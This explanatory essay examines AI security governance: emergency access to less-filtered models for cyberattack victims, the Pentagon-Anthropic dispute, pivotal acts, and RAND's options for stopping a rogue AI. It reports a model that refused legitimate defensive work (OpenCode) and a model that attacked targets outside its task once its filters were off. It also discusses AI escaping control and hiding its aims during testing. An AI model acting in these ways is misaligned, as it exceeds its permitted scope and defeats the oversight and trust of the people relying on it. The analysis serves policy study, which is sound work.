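Approval in advance suits a ministry in a country at war, which knows that attacks will come, better than it suits a small water company, which may never have heard of the programme and may have nobody to run the model. At a discussion reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026), Vaibhav Garg of the internet provider Comcast said that many organisations can't run such models, check the findings and patch their systems at scale.

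After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities access to Daybreak, technical help and up to $1 million in free use of its models. It has since committed $1 billion to a wider scheme of subsidies, training and support, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

### An emergency line

The Mint article by two Yale law students proposes an equivalent of 911 for Americans under cyberattack. Callers would get monitored access to top AI models without the usual filters for perhaps 72 hours. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could help verify callers. Nearly 7,800 critical-infrastructure organisations already use its free scanning service, and since late 2022 it has warned organisations more than 4,300 times that hackers were attacking them. The article adds that lying to a government agency is a federal crime,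 which should deter impostors.

The threat of prosecution in an American court might deter an American fraudster, but a state-sponsored group in another country has little reason to fear it. The line would therefore depend on its checks to screen out impostors. Suppose that 20 real victims and 80 impostors call. As in the running example, helping someone who faces a real threat gains 45 units, and helping someone who doesn't loses 15. A quick check passes 90% of the victims and 10% of the impostors.

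| How the line treats callers (illustrative) | Victims helped | Impostors helped | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps everyone | 20 | 80 | −300 |
| Uses the quick check | 18 | 8 | 690 |
| Uses the quick check, but half the impostors have stolen accounts that always pass | 18 | 44 | 150 |
| Uses a perfect check, but the delay halves effectiveness to 0.3 | 20 | 0 | 300 |

If only a fifth of callers are genuine, helping everyone does more harm than helping nobody. The quick check makes the line worthwhile because about 69% of the callers who pass it are genuine. A perfect check would be better still if it were fast enough to keep effectiveness above about 0.5.

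Delays would be longest when the most people needed help. The students mention a gang that locked up the systems of at least 600 businesses and infrastructure operators. If 600 victims called at once, and ten officials each handled one caller an hour, the last victims would wait 60 hours, which is longer than the entire 48-hour attack on OpenCode.

A thief can pass an identity check with a stolen account because the account belongs to a real customer. After the OpenCode breach, strangers ran up charges on customers' AI accounts, and one customer put his losses at $1,700. An account with looser filters would be worth more to a thief. Officials could verify a request by calling the victim company, but only if it had registered a phone number beforehand. A call is safer than email, which the attackers may be reading.

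CISA's list would leave out many organisations. A start-up that makes a coding tool may not count as critical infrastructure, and CISA may know nothing about it. If officials helped only organisations they already knew, the emergency line would mostly serve those that could most easily have got approval in advance. One compromise would be to give unknown callers something like Daybreak Blue immediately, and more dangerous tools only after a fuller check.

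Monitoring would let the supplier cut off an impostor, but it would also expose a real victim's private data to the supplier. Hugging Face was glad that its credentials never left its computers. If it had used OpenAI's models, it would have sent evidence to the company whose agents had attacked it, before either company knew whose agents they were. The 72-hour limit could also be too short. Anthropic took ten days to map the 2025 spying campaign, so investigators would need a way to renew their access.

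Involving the government would answer the complaint that AI companies settle such questions in private. The Broadband Breakfast panellists broadly agreed that companies should not do so, and Garg called for a public and transparent process. But the power to approve defenders would also let the government cut off their access. After the American government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, dozens of security leaders warned that the restrictions might weaken the country's defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

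### The Pentagon's missile question

The American military faced a similar problem as a customer. It depended on Claude, but Anthropic, the supplier, would not let the government use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, how these limits would work if missiles were on their way to the United States.

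Two articles describe the conversation differently. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) relies on people familiar with each side. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, which draws on Washington Post reporting, quotes a defence official's version.

| | Albergotti | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
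|---|---|---|
| When they spoke | Early December 2025 | January 2026 |
| Imagined attack | Hypersonic missiles | An intercontinental ballistic missile, in a nuclear strike |
| Amodei's alleged answer | The Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack | The Pentagon could call and they would work it out |
| Anthropic's response | "Patently false"; all its proposed contracts allowed missile defence | "Patently false"; it had agreed to missile defence |

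The Inquirer treats the two accounts as describing the same meeting. Neither article cites a recording or transcript, and the claims about Amodei's answer come from unnamed people on the government's side of a bitter negotiation. Anthropic had an equally strong interest in denying those claims. Anthropic's claim about the contracts would be easier to verify, since the drafts would show whether they allowed missile defence.

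On 24 February 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until that Friday to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, he threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth applied the label, which barred contractors from using Claude in military work.

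The military was still using Claude in its war with Iran when Ma (2026) reported this outcome on 7 March in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*. By then, OpenAI had reached its own deal with the Pentagon.

### Would it work, is it allowed, and who decides?

The argument over Amodei's answer mixes up three questions. One is whether Claude would be reliable enough to help. Amodei said that current AI could not power robotic weapons without putting troops and civilians at risk. Missile defence may be an easier case, because an interceptor fired at a false alarm may do little harm, while a nuclear missile that gets through could destroy a city. So even a model that rarely helped could be worth using, provided it didn't interfere with existing defences. But neither article explains what Claude would do to stop a missile. Defensive fire can also kill civilians, as it did in 1988 when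 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner they had mistaken for an attacking fighter. Any exemption for missile defence and "similar uses" therefore has to specify what the military may shoot at.

Access also depends on whether the contract permits the use. If Anthropic's account is right, it did not object to missile defence, and the Pentagon would not have needed to call the company. But a model can refuse a request that its supplier would allow. OpenCode was defending its own systems, and the models still stopped helping. Michael feared such a refusal after American forces used Claude in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the leader of Venezuela. He asked what would happen in the next operation if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" and left people at risk. Neither an "all lawful uses" clause nor an exemption for missile defence removes that danger.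 The Pentagon would have to test the exact model it planned to use, on realistic requests, well before an emergency.

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so there may be only minutes to decide on access. If Amodei did suggest a call, it was a bad plan, because an executive would know less about the attack than the officers calling him, and the call would use up time they needed. In practice, the people who wrote the rules beforehand would have made most of the decision, and the officers on duty would make the rest.

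### Who should write those rules?

Hegseth held that no company should dictate how the Pentagon makes operational decisions or object to individual uses. An elected government is responsible for the country's defence and has intelligence that a company can't see. Voters can also remove a government, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. Commanders can't "lead tactical ops by exception," as a Pentagon official told Albergotti, because they need to know that their tools will work.

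An "all lawful uses" standard is weak because the law may not cover what a new technology makes possible. Amodei argued that existing surveillance law does not account for what AI can do. The government would also often be the first to judge whether its own use was lawful, and courts might not hear about a secret programme for years.

The argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they know their models' faults and can state in advance what they won't sell. The military can then plan around the gap or buy from someone else. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the Pentagon should simply have cancelled the contract. Supplier limits work less well when there is only one supplier. Claude had been the only model cleared for classified work, so the Pentagon could not immediately replace it, and Anthropic's limits came close to being limits on the military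 itself. Michael's solution was to bring in several companies on identical terms. That protects the Pentagon if one company withdraws, but if the terms are "all lawful uses", it also removes the suppliers' limits.

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that a company might object, or a model might refuse, in the middle of an operation. This is a strong reason not to require a supplier's consent for each use, but a much weaker one against limits that both sides agreed on and tested beforehand. When signing a contract, a supplier could exclude whole categories of use and give up any right to intervene once an operation has begun. The two sides would still disagree about which categories to exclude. Albergotti cites an argument in Lawfare that Congress should set these terms, rather than a defense secretary and a chief executive. A law could bind every supplier and administration until Congress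 changed it, but Congress would have to pass it before the emergency, and it has often moved more slowly than the technology.

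## Should a powerful AI be used to stop a dangerous one?

Hugging Face used an AI model to investigate an attack by AI agents only after the agents had broken in. A developer or government with a more powerful model could try to disable a dangerous AI while it was still spreading, or to stop anyone from building one.

### The deployment problem

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a *deployment problem* for any careful developer that is close to building an extremely powerful AI. The developer's own system may cause a catastrophe if the developer moves too fast, but someone less careful may build such an AI first if it moves too slowly.

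Suppose the developer thinks its system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it deploys now, and that a year of safety work would cut this to 5%. During that year there is a 20% chance that a careless rival will deploy a system of its own, which would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If deploying now would stop the rival, the total risks are:

Deploy now: 10%

Wait a year: (0.2 × 50%) + (0.8 × 5%) = 14%

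The developer should deploy now. But if its system is twice as dangerous as it thinks, the risk is 20% if it deploys and 18% if it waits, so it should wait. A developer that stands to make a fortune may well underestimate the danger by that much. Testing may not correct the error, because training an AI not to misbehave could teach it to behave well only while people can stop it.

A careful developer can also do more than choose a date, especially if governments help.

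| Action | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Make its own systems safe | Telling real safety from good behaviour during tests |
| Measure the danger and show it to others | Tests that reveal hidden aims, and an audience willing to act |
| Agree with rivals not to race | Rivals who would also prefer to slow down, and competition law that allows the deal |
| Share safety methods but protect dangerous information | Security good enough to keep a state from stealing the model |
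| Help governments monitor projects worldwide | Agreed tests, and governments willing to enforce them |
| Deploy safe AI for defence | Justified confidence that it is safe, and enough capability to match the dangerous systems |

Ordinary competition gives companies little reason to do most of this. Even if making a system safe took only 10% more effort, one developer among many might skip it. The last action could make that less disastrous, because a rogue AI would have fewer software flaws to exploit if safe AIs had already helped people fix them. But safe systems would not prevent anyone from building a dangerous one, so the calculation above was too favorable to deploying now because it assumed that doing so would stop the rival.

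### The pivotal act

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicts that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He concludes that while only a few developers have artificial general intelligence, one of them must use it for a *pivotal act*, a single decisive action that prevents the others from building an AI that kills everyone.

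His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this. He chose it because it gives a rough idea of how powerful the AI would need to be, and because every real candidate he knows of is too extreme for mainstream politics.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI weak enough to be safe could not stop all the other developers. If people can't stop them on their own, they need an AI that can do things they can't, and an AI that capable could also kill them. They would have to trust it the first time they used it at full power. He thinks nobody is on course to know how to do that, so he uses the pivotal act mainly to test other people's safety proposals, rejecting any method that works only on weak systems.

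Yudkowsky would accept an AI that could carry out such an act if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A 50% chance of killing one billion, out of a world population of about 8 billion, makes K half a billion expected deaths. If the act would otherwise certainly work, the threshold rule favors using the AI when the chance of extinction without the act is above about 6%. If the AI would kill everyone when it failed, the threshold is 50%. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain without such an act, so his estimate is well above both thresholds. Someone who puts the chance at 5% should refuse in both cases.

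People also use "pivotal act" more loosely, to mean anything that delays dangerous AI by a few years. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects that the original definition required a large benefit that would still matter a billion years later. A commenter there replies that a delay can qualify if someone has a plan for using the extra years. Without such a plan, destroying AI chips would only postpone the problem until someone made more.

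### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that AI could cause human extinction and that the world must somehow stop unsafe projects. But he does not think this means the first developer to succeed should stop the others by force (*"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, 2022). He argues that the developer will probably have built other surprising systems before then, which it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help to regulate everyone.

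He also argues that the plan does harm before anyone carries it out. Rivals who learn of it will fear for their property and even their safety, so they will hurry to build their own systems first. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack again. The developer would also have to hire people willing to sabotage other companies, and might wonder whether those people would turn on it too. Once the developer had a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

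Critch does think humanity should have ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet, but he objects to AI developers planning to build them. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he imagines several states and companies each contributing part of a network that would detect rogue AI and shut down the computers running it. Because they would build it in stages, he expects it to cause less alarm than one company's secret plan.

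Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the network, how it would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. Other commenters raised the problem of false alarms and asked what a network based in the United States would do about a suspected AI in China or Russia. One pointed out that any software complex enough to recognise a rogue AI would probably be complex enough for the AI to hack.

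These replies show that Critch's network would also need to use force, or at least threaten it, against anyone who refused. They don't address his point about who should use that force. A group of governments can warn a developer, hear its objections and stop partway, while a company acting in secret has only its own judgement, which is how the unilateralist's curse arises. Critch admits that the necessary cooperation might never happen.

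The two men also disagree about whether smaller measures can add up to safety. In the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one commenter compares AI to a nuclear power station, which is kept safe mostly by many layers of protection and only rarely by heroic acts. Another replies that AI is too unlike anything before it for such comparisons to help. The comparison works if people survive the early failures and learn from them, as they have with the AI break-ins of 2026, but not if the first serious failure kills everyone, as Yudkowsky expects.

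### Would the holder of a decisive advantage use it?

Yudkowsky says what the leading developer must do, but that developer might do something else. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if one project gained a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate the world completely. The closest precedent, the American nuclear monopoly, is a poor one because the early arsenal was too small to guarantee victory.

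Bostrom suggested that a human organisation might hold back from using a decisive advantage because its leaders were satisfied with what they had, were unwilling to risk it, were unsure that they had the advantage, or could not agree. He thought that an AI pursuing its own goals would be less likely to hold back for these reasons. This is a problem for anyone planning a pivotal act, because the act would give an AI decisive power, and human hesitation would restrain the AI only if it remained under human control.

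Even a suspicion that the leader in the AI race would use its advantage gives rivals a reason to act first. One way to reduce that pressure is to make losing the race less disastrous, because a country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to prevent it by force. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) urge the United States to concentrate on resilience and on countering enemies' AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who builds the most advanced AI first.

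### RAND's three options

If prevention fails, a government may have to respond to an AI that has already spread. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three responses that the United States might attempt alone, at short notice and on a global scale. Vermeer assumes that the AI is running in many countries, or soon will be, and that it poses an imminent threat to the American government and to people in general. He thinks that if officials knew where the AI was running, they would probably do better with a more limited response, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres.

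A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 explosions. The United States has thousands of warheads, but it would need suitable designs and ways to deliver the warheads.

Nobody knows how well the pulse would work. A windowless building with metal siding can weaken it tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The electricity grid is more exposed, so the attack might cut off the AI's power, but it would also cut off everyone else's, which could make it harder for people to fight whatever was left of the AI. Unless other nuclear powers had agreed beforehand, the attack would look to them exactly like an American first strike, and they might retaliate. In the threshold rule, K would be enormous and e might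 be small. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option even against a threat to human existence.

**Shutting down the internet** would aim to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers disrupting the system that directs traffic between networks, disrupting the one that translates website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting the main exchange points and undersea cables.

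The United States would find it hard to do any of these alone. Most of the companies that carry the bulk of internet traffic are probably based abroad. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and traffic can often take another route. The naming system is the easiest target, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States and the other three in allied countries. But a capable AI could connect without names by using numerical addresses.

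An internet shutdown could disrupt hospitals, banks, power stations and emergency services around the world. It is less likely than a nuclear explosion to start a war, although a government that lost its communications without warning might suspect an attack was coming. A shutdown would also only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected computer and organise that work without the internet.

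Vermeer describes two kinds of AI that could be used against a rogue AI, though neither exists yet. The first, which he calls "digital vermin", would be programs that spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. The second, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find the rogue AI and delete it. Both would need to break into computers and adapt faster than the rogue AI could respond.

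Either could do less damage than the other two options, but it might get out of control and become a second emergency. A built-in off switch would help, unless the rogue AI found it and used it first. An American program that broke into computers in Russia or China could also create a diplomatic danger, because either government could mistake it for an ordinary cyberattack.

Vermeer thinks a counter-AI is more likely to work than the other options, but calls the idea highly speculative. He suggests combining all three, starting with the counter-AI, then restricting the internet, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. The order makes sense because each step would make the earlier ones harder to repeat. For example, a counter-AI can't pursue copies of the dangerous AI across a network that has been shut down.

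### What governments can prepare

Vermeer considered only options that the United States could carry out without lengthy coordination. If governments had already agreed on a plan, they could each act locally at the same time, which would do less damage than one country acting everywhere. They would also need to know who or what was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played the president's top security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security before recommending a response. Working this out could take days in a real attack, and a government that blamed a foreign state by mistake might start a war while the AI kept spreading.

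Some plans deal with a single type of emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), for example, concentrates on AI that escapes human control. A narrow plan can fail if the emergency takes an unexpected form. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as they did with Covid-19.

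*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends starting with a wide range of imagined emergencies and asking what the government would have to be able to do in each. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, who would notice? Which agency would be in charge, and would it have the legal power to make the computers' owner switch them off? Officials can answer these questions without estimating how likely the event is. This is useful because the UK's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or seem extremely unlikely.

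Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of emergency: loss of control, a seizure of power using AI, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Existing institutions seemed better able to improvise a response to the last two. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were useful in most scenarios. But when the team counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use. A government that prepared only the generally useful capabilities might therefore be well organised but unable to stop a dangerous AI.

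Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities the researchers rated, with no substitute for any of the 12. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. These results are tentative because the researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, gave each at most two ratings, and did most of the rating themselves.

### Could anyone trust the counter-AI?

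Suppose the capability in the running example is a counter-AI, and tests indicate a 10% chance that it would attack the wrong systems or turn on its users, causing another 100 units of harm. This raises K from 15 to 25 and the threshold from 25% to 42%.

That calculation assumes the tests are equally reliable whether or not the threat is real. But if the threat is real, an AI that probably passed similar tests has already escaped control, which is evidence that the tests miss something. Suppose the counter-AI has a 10% chance of going wrong in a false alarm but a 30% chance in a real emergency. Using it then gains only 15 units if the threat is real and loses 25 if it isn't, so the threshold for using it rises to a 63% chance that the threat is real. If the counter-AI's chance of going wrong in a real emergency is above 45%, the government should not use it even if it is certain the threat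 is real.

How much the government should distrust the counter-AI depends on what caused the emergency. If criminals stole a model and removed its safeguards, that gives little reason to distrust a model still under its developer's control. If the rogue AI hid its aims during testing, passing the same tests is very weak evidence that the counter-AI is safe. A counter-AI from another developer that used different methods would be a better choice, but the two AIs might still share a flaw.

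A hunter/killer AI has to be capable enough to beat the rogue AI while remaining under human control, and Vermeer suspects this may be impossible. Any limits that kept it obedient could also make it lose. It might have more computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used. This helps only if more computing power makes up for less freedom to act, and if the rogue AI hasn't taken over data centres of its own.

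The evidence from 2026 is discouraging. When British testers switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber filters, it sometimes attacked targets outside its task. An AI sent to hunt down and disable a rogue AI would also have to work without such filters, and staying on target would be its most important requirement. The test was not designed to imitate such a hunt, so it can't show how often the AI would attack the wrong targets. But it is a good reason not to deploy a similar model against other people's computers.

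Governments can trust an AI sooner with work that people can check. Hugging Face's staff, for example, could compare their model's answers with the log of the attack. A model could also search for copies of a rogue AI or write software patches for engineers to approve. But a rogue AI might move too fast for this kind of checking. A reasonable compromise would be to let the counter-AI act without approval only on computers whose owners had agreed in advance and could disconnect them. That would also avoid breaking into foreign networks.

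The compromise would not reach a rogue AI on computers whose owners had never agreed to it, or in countries whose governments refused to help. Officials would then have to choose between an unrestricted counter-AI and the other two options Vermeer assessed. He thinks none of the three is likely to be reliable, and concludes that it is imperative never to face that choice.
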